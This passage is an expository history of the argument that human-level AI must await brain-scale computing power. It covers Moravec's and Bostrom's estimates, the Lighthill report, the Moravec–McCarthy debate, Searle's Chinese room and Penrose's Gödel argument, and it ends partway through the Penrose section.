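# Early critics of machine intelligence and the argument that human-level AI must wait for hardware as powerful as the brain

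## What the hardware argument claims and how it yields a date

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that "the general critics of machine sapience will have good press" for a while yet. He used "machine sapience" to mean thought and awareness in a machine at or above the human level. He reasoned that it is probably foolish to expect computers to match human intelligence until they are as powerful as a human brain. If weak computers are the reason for doubt, the doubt should end once computers reach that power. This leaves open when that would happen and whether the critics based their case on weak computers in the first place.

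Vinge's reason rests on the hardware argument, the claim that nobody should expect human-level AI before computers have about the computing power of a human brain. Human-level AI here means a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can. Most of the people who worked out the argument in detail expected machine minds to arrive. The main one was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Vinge thought that greater-than-human intelligence would cause a "singularity", a rapid and unpredictable change in human affairs, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

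### The premises and the formula

The argument has three premises. A machine needs at least B operations per second to do what a human mind does. The machines of the day supply M operations per second, which is far less than B. And M doubles every T years. After t years, then, machines supply M × 2^(t/T) operations per second. Setting that equal to B and solving for t gives the wait:

t = T × log₂(B/M)

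The logarithm is the number of doublings that separate present machines from the brain. If the gap is a factor of one million, closing it takes about 20 doublings (2^20 = 1,048,576), or 30 years at 18 months each and 20 years at 12 months each. Moravec used the same gap in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He supposed a workstation of 100 MIPS (million instructions per second), a target of 100 million MIPS and a price of computing that halves every year, and got human-level AI in year 20. According to Moravec's *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), the computing that $1,000 could buy had already grown about a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, or one doubling every two years.

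Because B and M are inside the logarithm, large errors in them have little effect on the date. A tenfold error in B changes the wait by 3.3 doublings, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put at three to five years. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and calculated when computers would reach two estimates of the brain's power that differed by a factor of a thousand. The lower estimate gave a date between 2004 and 2008, and the higher one a date between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether computers doubled in speed every 12 or every 18 months. The thousandfold difference therefore moved the forecast by only 11 to 16 years. T, by contrast, multiplies the whole expression, so if computers take twice as long to double in speed, the wait is twice as long.

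M also depends on whose machine counts. Bostrom's dates were for the best supercomputers in the world, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers would have anything comparable. Moravec explored the same point in his reply to Hanson. If a funder dismissed all but ten of a thousand researchers and spent the savings on computers, each remaining researcher would have a $10 million machine, and the hardware would be powerful enough for human-level AI in year 14. He doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then.

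### Measuring speed, and extrapolating it

Moravec gave his 1998 figures in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), while other forecasters of the 1990s counted operations or calculations per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The usual unit today is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. No fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s, and MIPS are themselves a rough measure. Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's paper alongside Hanson, objected that a machine's MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. He still accepted the unit, because the estimates were good only to within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Moravec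 answered that his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two, which is one doubling in the formula.

A computer needs enough memory as well as speed. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec observed that computers have long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. He estimated the same ratio for the brain, so a machine with enough speed would normally have enough memory too. Joseph Carlsmith was more cautious in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If a machine cannot store its data or move them quickly enough, its arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in a brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

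Forecasters took T from Moore's law. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. He was writing about density, but speed rose along with it for decades, and forecasters came to use "Moore's law" for the growth of computing power in general. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) called the law "merely an observed regularity" that could stop holding at any time. In their review *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) classed it as a non-causal model, one that extends a trend without explaining what drives it.

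The trend has changed pace more than once. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reported that the doubling time fell from two years in the 1950s through the 1970s to 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s, which cut the wait implied by a millionfold gap from 40 years to 20. The speed of single processors stopped following the trend in 2004, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted, and chip makers had to turn to processors working in parallel. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015, later updated) shows computing per dollar growing tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century, but only every 10 to 16 years in the last six to eight years of the record. A millionfold gap, or six factors of ten, would take about 24 years to close at the faster pace and 60 to 96 at the slower one. That difference is far larger than any that Bostrom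 got from his two figures for the brain.

In 1998, Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, so his own later dates, 2015 to 2024, were further ahead than he trusted the method to predict.

### What the brain does and how it does it

That leaves B. The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. In Carlsmith's account, a typical neuron picks up signals from other cells through branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end, the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap to the next neuron and raise or lower its voltage. This junction is called a synapse. A neuron has thousands of synapses. Some have a stronger effect than others,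 and their strengths change with past activity in the two neurons they connect. These strengths probably store most of what a brain remembers.

One way to estimate B is to work out the computing power needed to simulate the brain neuron by neuron. Another is to work out the power needed to imitate what the brain does, using any program that turns the same inputs into the same outputs, which can take much less computing power. Moravec's figure for the whole brain allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce the joint work of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Bostrom's two figures differ by a factor of a thousand for much the same reason. He took the lower one from Moravec and got the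 higher one by assuming a separate simulation of every neuron.

Bostrom also argued that engineers might not learn how to replace a block of a thousand neurons with something simpler until they had a complete working model to experiment on. In that case, the savings in computing power would come only after human-level AI already existed, and the lower estimate could not be used to date its arrival. Simulating every neuron individually has a bigger problem than speed. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

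### Three reasons for doubt, and the one with a date

Some people who doubt that machines will think believe that no program could ever do it. The best-known of these critics are the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Others believe that thinking machines are possible but that the right ideas, or the right stock of knowledge, are still missing. John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI research, took this view in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* He thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec, his former student, blamed the hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled trying to get a mainframe to do simple stereo vision in the early 1970s and finding its power "hugely insufficient" to do even that in real time.

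Only Moravec's kind of doubt yields a date, because computing power can be measured and priced, and there are decades of data on it. If no program can think, the ratio of B to M is irrelevant, because no speed would be enough. Armstrong and Sotala report the view that even a machine with perfectly human behaviour would not refute some versions of Searle's argument, so those versions may not rule out anything an observer could check. If human-level AI needs new ideas, nobody can say how long the wait will be, because nobody has a unit for insights or a record of how fast they accumulate. McCarthy accepted this, writing that most AI researchers believed fundamental new ideas were required, and therefore nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come.

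MIRI set out two conditions for using a measure to forecast human-level AI: progress on the measure must be predictable, and a given level of it must reliably imply human-level AI. Computing power is easy to measure, and for several decades it came close to meeting the first condition. McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about whether it meets the second.

The answer may also differ by task. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's best examples of progress in step with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided precisely because they thought processor speed limited them. Those researchers had picked problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, and a curve of processor speeds can't be used to predict when such problems will be solved. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations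 per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. His reply is reasonable, but in making it he conceded that processing power alone would not be enough.

Vinge's remark is odd because he attributed the critics' good press to weak hardware, but the critics he named were Penrose and Searle, and a faster computer would not have changed either man's mind.

### A necessary condition or a sufficient one

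Vinge treated brain-scale computing power as a necessary condition, without which human-level AI probably could not be built. On that reading, the formula gives the earliest date at which it makes sense to expect such a machine, which may come decades later or never. Vinge thought the software would take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only on hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. If brain-scale power is a sufficient condition, the same formula gives the date of arrival. The arithmetic doesn't show which condition a writer has in mind, and it is easy to mistake "not before 2020" for "in 2020". Decades of brain-scale computers without human-level AI would refute the claim that such power is sufficient, but not the claim that it is necessary, which a human-level program on a far weaker machine would count against.

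Moravec stood somewhere between the two. He told Hanson that computer power was, under current circumstances, "the pacing factor for AI", though he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got an enormous machine. His dates therefore also depend on a premise that may be true but is not part of his formula, that software keeps up as long as hardware grows at its usual rate. Bostrom listed hardware, software and input/output devices as three distinct requirements. He argued that the hardware would almost certainly arrive well before 2050, but admitted that the time needed for the software was harder to analyse rigorously. He added that this difficulty also applied to anyone confident that AI was extremely far off.

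In modern machine learning, creating a program can take far more computation than running it. Programs get their abilities from training, which means running them repeatedly on examples and adjusting them each time. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's study needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a human-level program could therefore be far too slow to train one.

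The claim that such hardware is necessary also has weak points. Vinge himself raised the possibility, which he called farfetched, that a weaker computer could run a human-equivalent mind slowly. A computer a thousand times less powerful than the brain would need nearly three years to think through what a person thinks in a day, which is very slow but not absurd. A computer a million times less powerful would need some 2,700 years. For practical purposes, this exception matters only when the hardware gap is already fairly small.

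A more serious difficulty is that the argument needs B to be a minimum, and studying the brain cannot establish one. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many a new bridge will need. The count gives a number that is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. McCarthy would have gone further, since he held that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood the mechanisms the task requires. If he was right, B falls as designers come to understand those mechanisms, and computers lack the necessary power partly because designers do not yet understand them.

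The necessary condition also applies to past research. Bostrom wrote that the AI projects of the 1960s and 1970s could not have succeeded because their computers had less processing power than a cockroach. If so, critics cannot cite those failures as evidence that machines cannot think. Inadequate hardware can explain failures only until computers reach B. Later failures need another explanation, and both McCarthy and Searle offered one.

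## 1973–1981: Was AI short of computing power or short of ideas?

By the early 1970s, AI had achieved far less than its researchers had hoped when they entered the field. Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who worked outside AI, for an independent view. He spent two months reading the literature and questioning researchers. The council published his survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), and the contributors disagreed about how much of the field was worth funding.

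Lighthill found disappointment almost everywhere. Funders had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little to show for it. Programs could recognise speech only from tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and recognising handwriting seemed out of reach. The best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs. He had a higher opinion of work on specific industrial tasks and of computer models of the nervous system. He was harshest about the research between the two, which aimed at general-purpose robots with human skills such as coordinating hand and eye.

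Lighthill singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. If a program solves a problem by trying sequences of steps, with b options at each step, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. When b is ten, every extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a million times faster can look only six steps further in the same time. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The programs that worked avoided it by using a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings.

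Lighthill mentioned slow computers only in passing. He listed limited computer power among several reasons why robots were confined to table-tops and coloured blocks, and he complained about how much computer time a robot needed to tell everyday objects apart. He also noted that Terry Winograd's program, which could hold a typed conversation about such blocks, ran slowly even on a large computer. But he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend Winograd's methods to a much wider world, so a larger computer would have helped little. Unlike Dreyfus, he did not argue that computers could never think. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000.

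British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade because of his survey. The AI group at Edinburgh had been pressing the council for a DEC10, the American computer that most US AI researchers used.

McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He thought the main unsolved problem was how to represent general knowledge of the world inside a program. He then listed the field's real failings, including papers that reported a program's success without explaining how it worked, but slow computers were not among them. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) had taken the same position in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They allowed that computers might be too slow and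 too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

### Moravec's millionfold gap

Moravec, who was working on robot vision at Stanford, thought AI was short of computing power. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), an essay dated 12 May, compared the human visual system with the PDP-10. This was the standard computer in AI laboratories and the same line of machine that Edinburgh had wanted.

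He began with the optic nerve, treating its million fibres as an image of a million pixels. Neurons near the retina apply simple operations to such an image, for example to pick out edges or movement. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one such operation. Moravec therefore credited it with a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, so:

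1,000 operations per image × 10 images per second = 10,000 operations per second

On a PDP-10, a carefully hand-written program needed at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 × 256 pixels. A million-pixel image, about 16 times larger, would take 160 seconds. The visual system was therefore faster by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec cut this about tenfold, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and settled on 100,000 PDP-10s. The weakest number is the thousand operations per image. He inferred it from the thickness of the tissue, assuming that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, but nobody had observed what most of the tissue's layers were doing.

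His second estimate covered the whole brain. He measured a device's computing power by the variety of states it can move into next. If N next states are equally likely, the power is log₂N bits divided by the time the change takes. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 × 10¹² bits per second. For the PDP-10, he counted the instructions and memory locations it could choose among in a millionth of a second, subtracted the sequences that lead to the same outcome, and got at most about 10⁷ bits per second. He called the difference a factor of about a million.

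This measure doesn't account for whether the changes are useful, so a source of random noise would score very well. A computer's score also depends heavily on how one uses it. Moravec calculated that if engineers rewired a PDP-10-sized set of components for each new task, it could reach 10¹² bits per second, within a factor of 40 of the brain. Most of the gap between computer and brain came from running ordinary programs on a general-purpose machine. He accepted that inefficiency because writing programs is far quicker than designing circuits.

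Moravec explained the importance of computing power by comparing AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had always shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but it was "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, as with Langley's steam-powered aircraft. With enough power, Moravec argued, even a shingle will fly, and designers can work out the finer points of lift and turbulence on bad aeroplanes that can already fly. He thought AI had the equivalent of these bad aeroplanes in its "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but computers were too slow to run them, so researchers spent their time looking for solutions that needed less computation and might not exist.

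Moravec thought the gap could close in a decade. In 1976, $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. For the same money to buy a million, prices had to fall a thousandfold. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years, a rate at which this would have taken fifteen years. Moravec expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as manufacturers put processors into stoves, televisions and cars, and then a tenfold fall over the following five. That would require computing power per dollar to double every year, a pace that appears in his own later figures only in the late 1990s.

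A million separate computers would have been of little use, so Moravec devoted much of the essay to a network that would let them exchange messages and to ways of programming it. He admitted that the software was "only partly baked".

Moravec ends the essay by criticizing his colleagues. He claimed that early AI researchers had worried that their computers were too small, but that the field had since chosen to ignore the problem because people felt that nothing could be done about it and feared that funders would cut their support if AI looked impractical. He also accused influential researchers of snobbery, because they wanted to discover the laws of intelligence as physicists do those of nature and looked down on problems of scale and engineering. He wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, yet the results were still "embarrassingly sparse".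 Twenty years at that rate is a ten-thousandfold improvement. Moravec took the poor results as a sign of how far computers still had to go, but they are equally good evidence that speed was not the main problem.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976) responded in a short set of notes, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*, in a computer file dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. If both opinions are right, brain-scale computing power is neither sufficient nor necessary for human-level AI.

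McCarthy gave no argument for either opinion in the notes, but his review of Lighthill comes close to one. In it he pointed out that almost any proposed model of the neuron can serve as a building block for a universal computer, a result he credited to Marvin Minsky's 1954 doctoral dissertation. We therefore cannot infer from the structure of neurons which higher-level processes are possible. This is a fair reason not to copy the brain, but it does not answer Moravec's complaint about time, because a universal computer can run any program only if it has enough time and memory.

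McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase. This conceded a lot in practice, because a laboratory that accepted it would buy bigger computers for much the same reasons as one that agreed with Moravec. But he called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", and he used Moravec's numbers to propose a test.

By those numbers, one image needs a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours on a PDP-10. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force method of seeing could therefore demonstrate it on a single photograph by running it overnight.

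This is the best argument in the exchange. A computer too slow to steer a robot with such a program can still show whether the program works. Neither of Moravec's two popular essays on the subject reports such a demonstration. Memory was his one possible excuse. The PDP-10 held about 9.4 million bits, or roughly nine for each pixel of a million-pixel image, with almost nothing left over for the program. Disks could have held the rest, though using them would have slowed the program somewhat further.

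### The popular versions

Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a popular version first drafted in July 1976, repeated the sentence about known brute-force solutions unchanged, but he also made a better argument from his own research. He was writing a program to drive a vehicle around obstacles using only a television camera to sense its surroundings. The program needed several minutes of computing for each frame, and he often had to process tens of frames to find out whether a change had improved it, so a single trial took hours. Many of his more promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, stretching a trial to days or weeks. One was to take pictures more often than every two feet, which needed hardly any new programming.

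The same reasoning is a partial answer to McCarthy's test. At nine hours a picture, a KL-10 would take about eleven days to run a trial on thirty pictures, and a researcher who needed a hundred trials to get the method right would wait three years. Moravec could therefore say that slow computers were preventing people from finding the right programs. But if researchers still had to find those programs, the brute-force solutions were not "known", and the case for more power became one that McCarthy had already partly accepted, that fast computers help researchers get ideas.

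In this version, Moravec still expected the hardware for human-level AI within ten years, at about the price of a medium-sized to large computer of the day, and fifteen years later at no more than the price of a pocket calculator. He now said openly that machines would think on this schedule only if software kept pace, which he thought likely because large computers help greatly in writing programs.

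*The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec 1978), another popular version, which appeared in 1981, left out the brute-force claim. Moravec wrote that a computer must be properly programmed as well as powerful, and that the time this would take was "a matter of controversy". He also gave later dates for the necessary power, which would be available "at great cost in a decade" and cheaply by the end of the century. Instead of the hundredfold fall in prices he had predicted for the late 1970s, he assumed the usual tenfold fall every five years. He calculated that ten thousand of the supercomputers then on sale, costing $100 billion in total, would match a brain.

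He suggested 2010 for truly smart machines, basing the date on an analogy with evolution rather than on processor speeds. Evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about 300 million more to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so he expected the next step thirty years later. The analogy is weak because it treats two very different histories as the same sequence of steps, and the date depends on equating the programs of 1980 with simple vertebrates.

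The gap between computer and brain is still a million in this essay, but the numbers Moravec gave do not support it. In the opening pages, he wrote that a computer performs a million simple steps a second, while each of the brain's 40 billion neurons can switch a thousand times a second, which makes the ratio 40 million. Later he counted in bits, with about ten for a computer instruction and one for the switching of a neuron, which lowers the ratio to four million. He also made an arithmetic error in his vision estimate, converting 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million.

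| Comparison | Brain | Computer | Actual ratio | Moravec's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches or steps per second | 40 × 10¹² | 10⁶ | 40 million | 1 million |
| Bits per second | 40 × 10¹² | 10⁷ | 4 million | about 1 million |
| Visual operations per hour | 36 million | 30 | 1.2 million | 100,000 |

Moravec presented the bit estimate and the vision estimate as agreeing, because the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain and 100,000 is a tenth of a million. With the arithmetic corrected, the vision estimate alone implies a gap of 12 million for the whole brain. He could have reduced this figure with the tenfold allowance he made in 1976, but he did not mention it here. The errors change his dates only modestly. At a tenfold improvement every five years, a gap of four million takes three years longer to close than a gap of one million, and a gap of 40 million takes eight years longer.

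### What the evidence of the time could settle

Moravec's best evidence came from chess. In March 1977, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open, and in August 1978 it won one game and drew another while losing a match to the chess master David Levy. The program ran on a Cyber 176, which did 14 million instructions a second, about ten times as many as earlier chess computers. Moravec credited much of its success to that machine. McCarthy had predicted in his review of Lighthill that master-level chess would probably have to wait until programmers could easily give programs general patterns of play. The Northwestern results suggest that speed could take a chess program further than he expected, though they don't show how much of the improvement came from the machine rather than the program. Playing the same program on a fast computer and a slow one would have measured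 that directly.

Moravec could also have tested his argument on a faster computer. The largest scientific computers of the time were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10, and he complained that AI researchers were working on weaker machines than they had to. A few weeks on one of those computers would have let him try the ideas that were too slow for his own. If his vehicle had then driven much better, that would have been direct evidence that a lack of computing power was holding back robot vision. But the test would have covered only a hundredfold of the millionfold increase he was asking for, and it could not have shown that the remaining factor of 10,000 would be enough.

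Lighthill's explanation, the combinatorial explosion, did not settle the question, because it applies to programs that search through sequences of choices. In Moravec's vision calculation, the work grows only in proportion to the number of pixels and operations, so a computer a million times faster can do a million times as much. Hardware could therefore have been the bottleneck in the early stages of vision, even if faster computers would have done little for theorem proving.

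McCarthy had the stronger argument about whether existing ideas were enough. Moravec said that the solutions were known, so it was up to him to produce one, and he eventually stopped saying it. But McCarthy had no evidence for his other claim, that the computers of 1976 were already powerful enough. Only a program that reached human level on such a machine could have proved it, and failures could not refute it because a better program might always exist. In 2007 McCarthy was still making the claim about the computers of thirty years earlier, when AI laboratories ran PDP-10s.

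## 1980–1994: Critics who held that faster computers would not help

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about what AI was missing, but both expected machines to think one day. The best-known critics had other reasons for doubt. Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Penrose argued that mathematicians do something no program can do, and Dreyfus argued that everyday skill cannot be reduced to rules. A computer as powerful as the brain would not have affected Searle's or Penrose's argument, but it might have affected Dreyfus's, at least in the version he published in 1988.

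### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer only as a tool for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could infer that he did not from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

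Searle imagined himself locked in a room, doing a computer's job by hand with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules let him match symbols by their shapes and hand back other symbols in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and his replies answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand the stories. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand them either. He could follow any other set of rules without understanding, so the conclusion applies to every program, not only Schank's.

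In January 1990, Searle set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion in an article for *Scientific American*. The same issue carried a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California, San Diego. Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, quoted his version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols by shape and order alone (syntax).
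2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, programs neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. AI researchers at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He concluded that the system could not understand it either, because it was just a part of him. This inference isn't valid as it stands, since a part can have a property that the whole lacks. He also argued that the objection would absurdly imply that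 stomachs understand things, since a stomach also processes information at some level of description.

The objection to Searle that matters most for the hardware argument came from researchers at Berkeley and MIT. They imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing at every synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. The machine could even run many programs in parallel, as the brain presumably does. They argued that anyone who denies that this machine understands Chinese must also deny that the speaker does.

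Searle replied with another thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese operates a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, he looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understood Chinese. He wrote that the program is "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it copies the pattern of the firings but not the causal properties through which a brain produces understanding.

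A brain-scale computer would not change Searle's conclusion, because his argument already allowed for a computer that could simulate every neuron, which takes more computing power than imitating what the brain does. He believed that machines could think, since he regarded human beings as thinking machines. He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and perhaps so could something made of quite different materials. He considered this a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. Some researchers told him that future engineers would build devices with whatever causal properties thinking turned out to require. He did not object, but said this was no longer the claim he had set out to refute. He was asking for a different kind of hardware, which greater speed would not provide.

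Searle's argument did not rule out human-level AI, since he assumed that the Chinese room gives perfect answers. He denied that good answers are evidence of a mind when we know that a program produced them. He was a critic of machine sapience in Vinge's sense, which includes awareness, but his paper gave no reason to doubt that a program could do the work of Chinese-speaking staff.

### Replies to the Chinese room

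Marvin Minsky of MIT attacked an assumption that makes Searle's Chinese room persuasive, though he did not name Searle. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he criticised the idea that every mind contains a single inner self that does the understanding. If understanding required somebody inside the head, that somebody would need another one inside it, and so on. He thought understanding consists of many connected processes, and used the number three as an example. A child can recognise three things by counting them, by matching them with a standard set, by seeing a group of two and a group of one, or by seeing a square with a corner missing. The child understands "three" by being able to switch to another method when one fails, and none of these methods is the number's real meaning.

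If Minsky was right, no single part of a mind understands anything on its own, so it hardly matters that the man in the room feels he understands nothing. But this doesn't show that Schank's program understood anything. By Minsky's standard it probably understood very little, because it had few ways of dealing with a hamburger.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, brought speed into the debate by arguing in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that it is essential to intelligence. An animal that takes an hour to recognise a predator is not intelligent in any useful sense, however good its method. Moravec estimated in 1976 that the brain could make 40 trillion changes of state a second. If Searle's man with the water pipes made one change a second, he would need about 1.3 million years to work through one second of a Chinese speaker's thought. Dennett saw hardware as part of what makes a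 system intelligent, so he was closer to the hardware argument than Searle's other opponents were.

Searle insisted that speed was irrelevant, because a slow thinker would still be a thinker. He and Dennett were partly addressing different questions. Dennett's point that speed matters is strong if intelligence means coping with the world in time, but Searle was asking whether anything in the Chinese room knows what the symbols mean. If the slow version understands nothing, it is hard to see how running the same steps faster would produce understanding. Dennett can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about a conversation that lasts millions of years, so the impression that the slow version understands nothing is poor evidence.

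Churchland and Churchland made a similar point with an example from physics. In 1864, James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic who tries to refute Maxwell by waving a magnet in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves cannot be light. The magnet does produce waves of the right kind, but it moves too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵ for anyone to see them. The critic has wrongly treated his inability to see the waves as evidence about what light is. The Churchlands thought that Searle had made the same mistake about meaning, and that Searle's third premise already contained most of his conclusion.

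They nevertheless agreed with him that the room does not understand Chinese. They objected that he could not know this from his thought experiment, when nobody had a good theory of how brains produce meaning. That objection seems right, but it only leaves strong AI unrefuted and gives no reason to believe it.

Searle had also extended his argument to networks of simple processors working in parallel, by imagining a gymnasium full of people who pass signals to one another. Churchland and Churchland calculated that a fair simulation, with a person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If such a system copied all the brain's pathways faithfully, it might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and they held that the natural assumption would be that it could think. They pointed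 out that no neuron understands English either, although the brain as a whole does. Unlike Dennett, they were willing to accept that an extremely slow system could think if it had the right structure.

They also asked which of the brain's causal properties a thinking machine would need, which Searle had not specified. Presumably it need not be able to rot and smell, as a brain can. Carver Mead at the California Institute of Technology had built chips modelled on a cat's retina and a barn owl's inner ear, and their output closely resembled that of the real organs although they contained no brain chemicals. Mead's chips show that experiments can settle, function by function, what a substitute for nerve tissue must have in common with the original. They do not refute Searle, since nobody claimed that they saw or heard anything.

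### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose relied on a mathematical theorem rather than a thought experiment like Searle's. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued from this theorem that people can see truths that no program can establish. His fuller version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) concerns computations that never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Anyone who knows why two even numbers add up to an even number can see that this search will run forever.

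Suppose all the programs that take a whole number as input are numbered, and let C_q(n) stand for program q running on the number n. Suppose that one program, A, contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Given q and n, A stops only when it concludes that C_q(n) runs for ever. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that this conclusion is never wrong.

Now consider only the cases in which the two numbers are the same. A(n, n) depends on a single number, so it must be equivalent to some program on the list. Call that program number k. Then:

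A(n, n) = C_k(n)

and, when n is k itself:

A(k, k) = C_k(k)

If this computation stopped, A would have established that C_k(k) runs for ever. But this computation is C_k(k), so that is a contradiction. So C_k(k) never stops, and A can never establish that fact. But a mathematician who has followed the reasoning can apparently see that C_k(k) never stops, so A did not contain all of the mathematician's methods. The same reasoning works for any other sound program.

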